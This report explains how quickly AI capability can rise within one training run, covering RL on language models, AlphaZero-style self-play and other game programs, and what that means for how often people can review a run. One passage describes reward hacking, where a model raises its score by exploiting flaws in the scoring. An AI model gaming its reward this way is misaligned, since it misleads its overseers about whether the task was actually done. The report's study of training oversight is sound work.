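# How fast AI capability rises within a single training run, and what that leaves for human review

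## What a training run is and why its speed matters to the people overseeing it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting the weights, from a starting model to a final one. The people responsible for a run usually see the model only occasionally during this process. If they look once a week, they need to know how much the model can change in that time.

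An AI system can sometimes gain nearly all of its ability in less than a week of training. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, began with random moves and overtook a champion chess engine after four hours, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Late in a run, when scores have levelled off, a week may bring almost no improvement.

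A human review is a point at which people examine a training run or its outputs and can stop or change the run. Their findings apply only to the weights they examined. If training continues while they work, the model they cleared on Monday will have changed by Friday. The faster its capability is rising, the more out of date their findings will be.

### Steps, checkpoints and two kinds of training

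In each step of training, the software runs the model on a batch of material, works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the result, and shifts all the weights a little in the better direction. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, reports that the run for a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 such steps.

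The software periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which engineers can test or restart from. (Some writers also call a review by people a "checkpoint", but here the word means only the saved copy.) Automatic tests during a run are frequent and take little effort. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) scored their models every 100 steps on 1,000 problems held out of the training material. Over their longest run, of 7,400 steps, that schedule gives 74 scores without anyone having to read an answer.

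Language models go through two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model receives large amounts of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. RL normally starts from pretrained weights, so the final model of one run becomes the starting model of the next.

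Pretraining has used much more computation than RL. Khatri and colleagues put the RL run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one specialised chip running for an hour), or 3.75% of the computation used in pretraining. That run raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Developers have since used far more computation for RL. The same paper cites a more than tenfold increase between two successive OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3.

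### One step on one problem

For example, a model might be given a maths problem with a known answer and write 16 separate solutions. The solutions differ because the model picks each token partly by chance, using probabilities that its weights determine. Each solution is an episode, which means one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the score. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a score, called the reward, of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

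Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is then 0.25. The software subtracts this average from each reward, which leaves +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one, so the adjusted rewards sum to zero. It then shifts the weights in proportion to these numbers, making the tokens in the correct attempts somewhat more probable and the tokens in the wrong attempts somewhat less probable.

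This procedure does not check the reasoning, so a solution that reaches the right number through a muddled argument gets the same +0.75 as a clean proof. A rising score therefore gives reviewers direct evidence about the model's answers but only indirect evidence about how it reaches them.

DeepSeek's run made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, which comes to 512 episodes a step and about 5.3 million over the whole run. Each step changes the model only a little, partly by design. Many recipes limit the change through a method called clipping. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that under a common setting, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2% in one round. These increases compound, so 25 rounds at that limit would raise the same token from 1% to about 95%. Actual runs need not change this fast, but the calculation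 shows how thousands of small steps can add up to a different model.

The subtraction of the average has a consequence that shapes the speed of a whole run. If all 16 attempts are correct, the average is 1, every attempt is exactly average, and each one gets zero. If all 16 are wrong, the same thing happens. Either way the problem teaches the model nothing in that step. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived the exact size of the effect for GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, which also divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k correct attempts out of G, the strength of the update is √(k(G − k))/G. For 16 attempts that gives:

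| Correct out of 16 | Correct attempt, minus average | Wrong attempt, minus average | Strength of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| 4 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.43 |
| 8 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | +0.06 | −0.94 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0 | – | 0 |

Researchers disagree about whether dividing by the standard deviation matters much. Bay and Yearick argue that it does. In their simulation of 6,000 simplified problems, performance on the hardest ones improved with the division but stalled without it. Khatri and colleagues found that three variants performed similarly on a real language model, which makes their result the better guide to a full-scale run.

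Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts agree with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With 16 attempts, that is 1% at p = 0.25 but 85% at p = 0.01, so a problem just within the model's reach usually contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 216,000 maths problems with recorded solve rates and found that 44% of groups would give no signal at eight attempts each. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports from the logs of an actual run, also with eight attempts, that 58.8% of steps gave no signal and that the share grew from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late.

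Progress slows partly because the model comes to solve more of the problems on every attempt, and those problems no longer help it improve. *DAPO* found that the number of such problems kept growing during training, so its method keeps sampling until the batch contains only problems with mixed results. Khatri and colleagues drop problems from the batch when the attempts all succeed or all fail, and permanently retire any problem the model already solves at least 90% of the time. Both changes raised the score at which their runs were projected to level off. A run therefore keeps improving as long as it has problems the model solves some of the time, and the people who choose the problems have a good deal of control over how long that lasts.

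### Where the score comes from

The maths example depends on a verifiable reward, a score that a program can compute without human judgement. For code, the program can run a set of tests. For mathematics, developers sometimes rewrite the question so that the answer is easier to check. Where an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, *DAPO* used a language model to change the question so that the answer became the whole number a + b + c.

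Human grading could not keep up with this. At five minutes per solution, grading the 512 episodes in one of DeepSeek's steps would take one person a working week, and grading the whole run would take more than 200 years of full-time work. Where no program can check the answer, developers commonly score responses with a second network, a reward model, trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. This is much faster than human grading but less reliable than checking answers with a program. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests but not for reasoning tasks, because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring without doing the task better. For the same reason, it used preference-based scores only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last training stage.

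Games have a built-in verifiable reward, since the rules determine who won. They also allow self-play, which is reinforcement learning in which the opponent or task-setter is a copy of the learner. AlphaZero uses a network that takes the board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses both to choose moves for the two sides. When the game ends, the rules score it −1, 0 or +1, and the software adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The next games use the new weights. The training uses no human games. Because the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, the result stays uncertain, much as it does with a maths problem that the model solves 4 times in 16. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess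 in nine hours.

### Pass rates and ratings

Measuring how fast capability rises during a run requires a metric. For problems with right answers, the usual choice is pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in one attempt. In practice, evaluators average several attempts at each problem to reduce noise. A related metric, pass@k, is the share of problems the model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with success probability p, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the expected pass@k as 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 99% when p = 0.25 and k = 16.

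The formula applies to individual problems, not to the average score on a whole test. Suppose two models both score 25% at pass@1. One has a 25% chance of solving each problem, so its pass@16 is 99%. The other always solves a quarter of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@16 is still 25%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) notes that estimating pass@k by putting the observed success rate from a limited number of attempts into the formula gives results that are too low on average. The standard method instead calculates the fraction of all possible selections of k attempts, out of the n actually made, that contain at least one success. For 4 correct attempts out of 16 and k = 4, the simple formula gives 68% and the standard method gives 73%.

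A wide gap between pass@k and pass@1 means that the model can produce solutions it does not produce reliably. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns against using pass@k to forecast pass@1 after more training, because pass@k describes the current model and neither predicts nor limits what training can achieve.

Games have no fixed list of problems, so researchers rate players against each other on the Elo scale. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

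E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. A player rated 1,800 who meets one rated 1,600 should average 0.76 points a game. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. Only differences between ratings carry meaning, and only within the pool of players who produced them. Silver and colleagues therefore had successive versions of AlphaZero play one another and an established program whose rating was already public. They also note that strong chess players draw so often that the scale is compressed, which makes a gain of 100 points in chess hard to compare with the same gain in another game.

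### Three speeds

"Fast AI progress" can mean the rise in capability within one training run, the improvement from one released model to the next, or the pace of the whole field. This report covers the first. The other two get more public attention, and their figures are easy to misapply to a single run.

Improvement between releases reflects many runs, new data and changes of method. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes one such improvement, measured by the evaluation group METR, which rates models by how long the hardest programming tasks they can manage would take a person. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, twice the figure for the leading model of two months earlier, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Even a perfect measurement would not show how quickly the ability appeared during training.

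METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined internal data on how quickly the company's models were improving. Benchmark scores had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, according to findings quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The factor falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other labs, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check these numbers closely. The numbers also measure progress across a series of models, and a company can double that pace by starting runs more often, without capability rising faster within any single run.

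Across the field, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task models can complete has recently doubled about every 3.5 months, compared with 7 months in the older estimate. That is growth of roughly 5% a week. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on competition problems rose fivefold during a single training run, whereas anyone who planned weekly reviews of a run around the 5% figure would expect the model to barely change from one review to the next.

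## Choosing a clock and a human baseline

AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, which amounted to 300,000 steps, or about 20 million games by the count in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025). All three figures describe the same training, but reviewers can use only the hours to schedule their work. They also need a scale on which equal gains look equal, and a stated group of people for the model to beat.

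### Six clocks

| Clock | What it counts | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Rounds of changes to the weights | How far through its schedule is the run? |
| Episodes | Complete attempts at a task | How much practice does the model need? |
| Arithmetic operations | Additions and multiplications | How much computation does the method need on any hardware? |
| Accelerator-hours | Specialised chips multiplied by hours | How much machine time does the run use up? |
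| Wall-clock time | Hours since the run began | When do people need to look? |
| Calendar time | The run plus the preparation for it | How long does it take to get here from nothing? |

Steps are the easiest to record, but they vary in how long they take. AlphaZero took about 75,000 steps an hour in chess and about 21,000 in Go, by Silver and colleagues' figures. Steps can also slow down within a single run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each step used more GPU-hours as the language models' answers grew longer. The models' progress curves had much the same shape whether plotted against steps or GPU-hours, but the estimates drawn from them sometimes differed. For one model, the estimated ceiling (the score it would approach with unlimited further training) was 47% by GPU-hours and 46% by steps on a mathematics competition, but 49% and 38%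 on a coding test.

Accelerator-hours have a different weakness because they include time when chips sit idle. Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of scheduling the same kind of training. Both levelled off at similar scores, but one reached that level in fewer GPU-hours because its chips spent less time waiting. Counting arithmetic operations excludes idle time and also allows comparisons between old and new chips.

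People who compare training methods therefore care about computation, while overseers care about wall-clock time. A run can use less computation and still take longer. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained a program called KataGo on about 27 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years. Facebook's ELF OpenGo had used 2,000 GPUs for 13 to 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo ended up stronger with about a fiftieth of the computation, but its run took at least five days longer.

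Adding machines shortens a training run's wall-clock time without changing the amount of computation. AlphaZero's four hours used more than 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, and the same computation would have taken one chip over two years. KataGo's training would have taken about six hours if it had been spread perfectly over ELF's 2,000 GPUs. Real runs lose some of that gain because each step has to wait for the weights from the one before. Still, a developer with spare chips can make a run much faster without any advance in method, so an overseer who knows only the computing budget does not know how fast the model will change.

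Wall-clock figures also need to come with details of the set-up. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero took 8 hours to pass the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Google DeepMind (2018) gives 30 hours for the same milestone.

None of these hours include preparation. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, but the whole study took more than 400,000, much of it spent choosing the recipe for the long run. Most of AlphaZero's algorithm likewise came from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program. Calendar time is the right clock for estimating how soon a new kind of system could appear, but it is of little use to people watching a run that has already started.

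### A scale that does not flatten at the ends

A model that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy has halved its errors, but the gain is barely visible on a chart of accuracy. The 2017 blog post *Performance Trends in AI* first claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing, then withdrew the claim for this reason. On a logarithmic scale of error rates, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady, apart from a jump in 2012.

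The log-odds scale deals with both ends. For a pass rate p, the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

which gives −1.39 at 20%, 0 at 50% and +1.39 at 80%. The Elo formula has the same shape, so log-odds convert easily into rating points. Treat the whole problem set as one opponent with a fixed rating, and count each solved problem as a win. A difference in log-odds multiplied by 174 is then the equivalent difference in Elo points. Going from 20% to 50% is worth about 241 points, and so is going from 50% to 80%.

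Treating a test as a single opponent is a simplification, because real tests mix easy and hard problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. In their model, the log-odds of a score equal α(C − D), where C is the AI model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is smaller when the problems vary more in difficulty. A model scores 50% when C equals D, and the same gain in capability moves the score less when α is small. The Elo conversion is therefore safe for comparing checkpoints on one test, but a 100-point gain on one test may not represent the same gain in capability as 100 points on another.

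Log-odds should be calculated over the range of scores that is actually possible, because guessing alone earns about 25% on four-option questions and errors in a test can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Log-odds also magnify noise near the ends of the range. On a test of 1,000 problems, going from 990 correct to 995 adds about 120 Elo points, as much as going from 50% to 67%, but a difference of five problems could easily be luck.

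### An invented ten-day run

The example from here on is an invented run in which a developer trains a language model by RL on problems with checkable answers. The run uses 500 accelerators around the clock, or 12,000 accelerator-hours a day, and by the end it is slightly larger than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's. The developer tests checkpoints on problems kept out of the training material. Paid contractors score 50% on the same problems.

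| Day | Accelerator-hours | Pass rate | Log-odds | Elo points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | −1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 29% | −0.90 | 85 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 39% | −0.45 | 163 |
| 3 | 36,000 | 48% | −0.08 | 227 |
| 4 | 48,000 | 54% | 0.16 | 269 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 59% | 0.36 | 305 |
| 7 | 84,000 | 65% | 0.62 | 349 |
| 10 | 120,000 | 70% | 0.85 | 389 |

The pass rates follow a formula that researchers often fit to RL runs, which the section on forecasting explains. The model seems to improve steadily over three days when measured in percentage points, with gains of 9, 10 and 9, but its Elo gains shrink each day, from 85 to 78 to 64.

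The crossing time is the time from the start of a run until the model's score passes the human baseline. Here it is about 3.3 days, or 40,000 accelerator-hours. With 1,000 accelerators and no loss of efficiency, the run would still need 40,000 accelerator-hours to pass the baseline, but would do so before the end of day 2.

A reviewer who looks once a week sees the model score 20% at the start, far behind the contractors, and 65% on day 7, well ahead of them, with no review in between. With twice the machines, the run would finish on day 5 and the second review would come too late to change it.

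### Which people the model has to beat

The contractors' 50% is only one possible baseline. Suppose the average contestant in a competition using these problems scores 30%, a specialist 68% and the world champion 90%. The same run passes the average contestant at about day 1.1 and the specialist during the ninth day, and it never reaches the champion. Depending on the baseline, "above human level in a day" and "still below human level after ten days" could both be accurate headlines.

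Published baselines vary just as widely. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *mapping ai capabilities to human expertise on the rosetta* collects them for a range of tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, one computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Even two groups of PhD-level experts differed on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with one scoring 81% and the other 70%. That gap is about 110 Elo points, and from day 3 onwards the model in the invented run takes more than three days to gain that much.

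Some of the variation comes from how researchers run the tests. The lab notes that human scores come from studies with different time limits, incentives and access to tools, and that most of its groups have only two to four scores each. When the lab added common-sense tests to its technical ones, average people scored as more capable than domain experts, because the average people had mostly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for AI, while the experts had taken difficult science tests. A crossing time is hard to interpret without knowing how many people took part, under what conditions, and how their test differed from the model's. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state these details.

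In games, the baseline is often another program. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo overtook ELF, so it had probably passed those professionals too. In chess, AlphaZero took four hours to overtake Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person, so it must have passed the best humans sooner.

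### Decades for the field, hours for a run

The research project AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans in several fields. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that this took about 49 years in chess, from 1957, when a program was rated around 800, to 2006, when the top program's rating passed the highest human rating. The 1957 rating comes from a chart with no stated source, so the start date is uncertain.

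The end date depends on the measure used. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, nine years before the ratings crossed. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, counted until programs passed Kasparov and got about four decades.

Programs crossed the human range much more quickly in image classification. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that they went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. The untrained baseline was the median score of five people, 81%. The winning program of 2012 scored 84.7%, above that median but below the best of the five, who scored 89%. If that person's score had been the baseline, the three years would have started later.

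Four AI Impacts pages give estimates for other fields: *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, which covers an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs.

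| Task | Range covered | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best human, 1957–2006 | about 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to best human, about 1956–1994 | about 38 |
| Go | Beginner to best human, before 1987 to 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner to high professional | about 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | about 10 |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained person, 2012–2015 | 3 |

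The rows cover different parts of the human range, so they do not form a ranking. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that tried to extend these histories, found that for some tasks researchers had tested programs only against experts, so there is no date for when AI passed a beginner at those tasks.

In Go, figures like these are compatible with crossing times of a few hours. Grace estimates that crossing the whole human range took over 30 years. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) counts six months between the time when no program had beaten a professional and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero, starting from random play, overtook the original AlphaGo after 36 hours.

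These figures are compatible because they time different things. The decades include the time spent inventing the methods, building faster chips and trying ideas that failed. A run starts after all of that is finished. AlphaGo Zero still passed through the human range during its run. According to the textbook, it learned standard corner openings for beginners and later more advanced ones. Tests run on its checkpoints every few hours could have detected each stage.

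*How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, an online discussion of the gap between the weakest and strongest human thinkers, argues that the hours AlphaZero spent training are not evidence of a narrow human range, because chess and Go programs had reached a weak human level decades earlier. It allows that self-play may be more relevant to forecasting how quickly a transformative AI system would pass human level. For someone overseeing a run, the hours are a better guide than the decades, because the training method already exists when the run begins. Others can then reuse the method without repeating the research. Wu reports that several people used KataGo's published code to train programs from scratch to strong amateur level within days, some on a single GPU.

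## Self-play in games: runs that passed human level in hours, days or months

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. Two months later DeepMind published AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Researchers have since used self-play on games with hidden information and much longer matches. Some of those runs took a week and one took ten months. The reasons for the difference help us judge how quickly a new run could pass human level.

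### How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn

Both programs combine a search with a neural network that outputs move probabilities (p) and an estimate of the final result (v), from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

To choose a move, the search runs many simulated lines of play from the current position. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 per move, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. At each position along the way, the search follows the move with the highest value of

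Q + C · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the move has led to so far, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the number of tries for all moves from that position, and C is a constant. The search therefore favours moves with a high average evaluation or a high probability, but a move's probability counts for less the more often the search tries the move. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average for every move that led there.

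Suppose the network gives a probability of 60% to a natural-looking move A and 10% to move B. The search tries A first but finds a strong reply a few moves later. A's average evaluation falls, and most of the remaining simulations go to B. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations, the search gives it a probability of 75%. The program uses these search probabilities, written π, to choose its move, and stores them for training.

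When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for positions where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the others. AlphaZero adds 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures how far the network's estimate was from the actual result. If v was 0.2 and that player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, so in the example training pushes B up from 10% towards 75%. In the third term, θ stands for all the weights and c is a constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term penalises large weights, which makes the network less likely to fit chance patterns in the recent games. The updated network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

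*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as its own teacher. The network can learn from the search because the search checks the network's estimates against later positions, and sometimes against the actual end of the game. The AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues argues that many of the errors in individual estimates cancel out when the search averages over many positions. After training, the network immediately proposes a move that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search can start from there. If the search only ever confirmed the network's own move probabilities, training on its results would teach the network nothing about which moves to choose, much as a model learns nothing from a maths problem it solves on every attempt.

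AlphaGo Zero was far stronger with search than without it. In a tournament at five seconds a move, the final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when the network just played its most probable move. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. A test of the network alone would have placed it slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Evaluators therefore need to report how much computation a checkpoint could use for each answer along with its test result.

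Some of the speed probably comes from how much information this method gets from each game. A 200-move game gives the network 200 sets of move probabilities to learn from, as well as the result, whereas a written maths solution in the RL described earlier gets a single score.

### AlphaGo Zero's runs of three days and 40 days

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After 36 hours of training, it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 and had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two against each other under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0.

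The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. At about 200 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, each game takes 80 seconds, so playing them one after another would take about 12 years. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives 150 moves as the length of a typical Go game, which would reduce the total to about nine years. To fit 12 years of play into three days, the system had to run about 1,500 games at once.

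AlphaGo Zero reached human level in days, but it needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, less than 4% of AlphaGo Zero's total. The method reaches human level in days only where a computer can generate millions of games quickly.

The AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues includes games from several stages of training. At 3 hours the program concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. At 19 hours it was using basic ideas about territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. By 70 hours its games involved several battles at once. People learn ladders, which are long capturing sequences, early on, but the program learned them much later in its training, so a reviewer who judged it by its handling of ladders would have underestimated it.

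The self-taught program's accuracy at predicting human moves was also a poor guide to its strength. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design to imitate games between people. This network played better at first and always predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

Throughout the run, the software saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about every six minutes, and tested it in 400 games against the best version so far. The checkpoint took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and a checkpoint of equal strength would pass by luck about 2% of the time. The test was entirely automatic, but it left a record of when each clear improvement occurred.

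DeepMind then trained a network with twice as many blocks of layers for 40 days, over 29 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Master on day 21 (Engelking, 2017, *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*). Master was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. At the end of the run, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11 and had a rating 327 points higher, so it gained roughly 17 Elo points a day over the last 19 days. In the shorter run, the program had gone from random moves to winning every game against AlphaGo Lee after three days of training.

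### AlphaZero and the two figures for Go

AlphaZero dropped the 55% test and always generates games with its latest weights, so a bad update can affect the games the network learns from next. In practice this does not seem to have caused trouble. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., *Science*, 2018) reports that independent runs reached similar strength.

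The table gives the time AlphaZero took to pass an established program in each game. The TPU-hours count only the 5,000 first-generation TPUs that generated the games. The last row uses the *Science* figures, and the other rows use figures from the 2017 preprint.

| Game | Program passed | Time to pass it | Steps | TPU-hours | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 4 hours | 300,000 | 20,000 | 9 hours |
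| Shogi | Elmo | under 2 hours | 110,000 | under 10,000 | 12 hours |
| Go (2017) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 | 40,000 | 34 hours |
| Go (2018) | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 74,000 | 150,000 | 13 days |

The two Go runs had the same baseline and used the same number of chips to generate games. The later run passed AlphaGo Lee in fewer than half as many steps, but it took nearly four times as many hours because each step took about nine times as long. The *Science* paper presents the final evaluation, so 30 hours is the better figure to quote for Go. The chess figure is the same in both versions.

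The preprint's chess match drew more criticism than its training times. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, which the blog post *truth from zero* (2017) calculates is a lead of only about 100 Elo points. The post also reports widespread complaints that Stockfish had to spend one minute on every move, whether it was an obvious recapture or the turning point of the game. For the *Science* paper, DeepMind ran a longer, fairer match with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero still won, with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, but its lead fell to about 52 points.

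DeepMind measured the crossing times in games at one second per move. In the preprint, AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so with more time per move it might have passed Stockfish even earlier in the run.

### Slower runs and cheaper runs

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five defend bases on a large map. One training run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, but only 180 of those days went into training because of restarts and returns to earlier versions. On 13 April 2019, the program beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. The match allowed only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and hand-written rules handled some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. Berner and colleagues then opened the program to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but 29 teams beat it at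 least once.

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build up an economy and an army. It ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. This is a lower baseline than a world champion. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games, which alone was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time (DeepMind, 2019). Its 44 days of training started from that level. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating the work would cost an independent researcher about $3.2 million.

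Self-play can take little compute even in games with hidden information. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, trained the program Pluribus for eight days on one 64-core server with no GPUs. Pluribus then beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em.

Self-play programs took longer to become strong at Stratego. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an opposing piece is only when two pieces fight. DeepMind's program DeepNash reached what *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls human-expert level. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third among professional players on the Gravon game site, so the best human players were still stronger.

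In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, a university-led team (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) trained a Stratego program called Ataraxos for one week on 16 H100 GPUs. A second network, which estimates what the hidden pieces are, took four more days on four GPUs. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to study its play and look for weaknesses, and the program could not adapt to him.

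The most recent of these runs used even fewer GPUs. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four GPUs to play an online war game with hidden territory. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings during a two-month trial.

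| Program | Game | Training time | Computation | What it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Go | 19 days | about 12,300 GPU-hours | ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program |
| Pluribus | Six-player poker | 8 days | about 12,300 CPU core-hours | Professionals |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 180 days over ten months | 770 petaflop/s-days | World champions |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | 44 days, after imitation | about 405,000 TPU-hours | 99.8% of ranked players |
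| Ataraxos | Stratego | 7 days, plus 4 for the second network | about 3,100 GPU-hours | Most decorated player |
| Straka and colleagues' program | Generals.io | 7 days | about 670 GPU-hours | Two strongest players |

A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second. The chips range from ordinary processor cores to H100s, so the computation column allows only a rough comparison of the runs. The times are upper limits on how long each program took to pass human level. Niemeijer, for example, played Ataraxos after its training had ended, and the program may have passed his level several days earlier.

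### Why some runs took so much longer

Hidden information makes self-play less stable. In chess the best move depends only on the position, but in Stratego or poker the value of a bluff depends on how often the player bluffs in similar situations, because an opponent who knows the pattern can exploit it. Training against only the latest version can then cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if one version always plays rock, the next learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again.

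Developers have dealt with this in different ways. OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against older versions of itself. AlphaStar trained a league of 12 programs, some of which specialised in finding the others' weaknesses. Training them side by side multiplied the computation but not the number of days. Sokota and colleagues trained only against recent versions and controlled the size of the updates instead. They started with large updates but added a strong pull towards varied play, and reduced both as training went on.

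Hidden information also makes it harder to search ahead. A program can consider all 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em, but not the more than 10^33 possible arrangements of pieces in Stratego. DeepNash did not search at all. Ataraxos uses its second network to guess plausible arrangements and searches from those.

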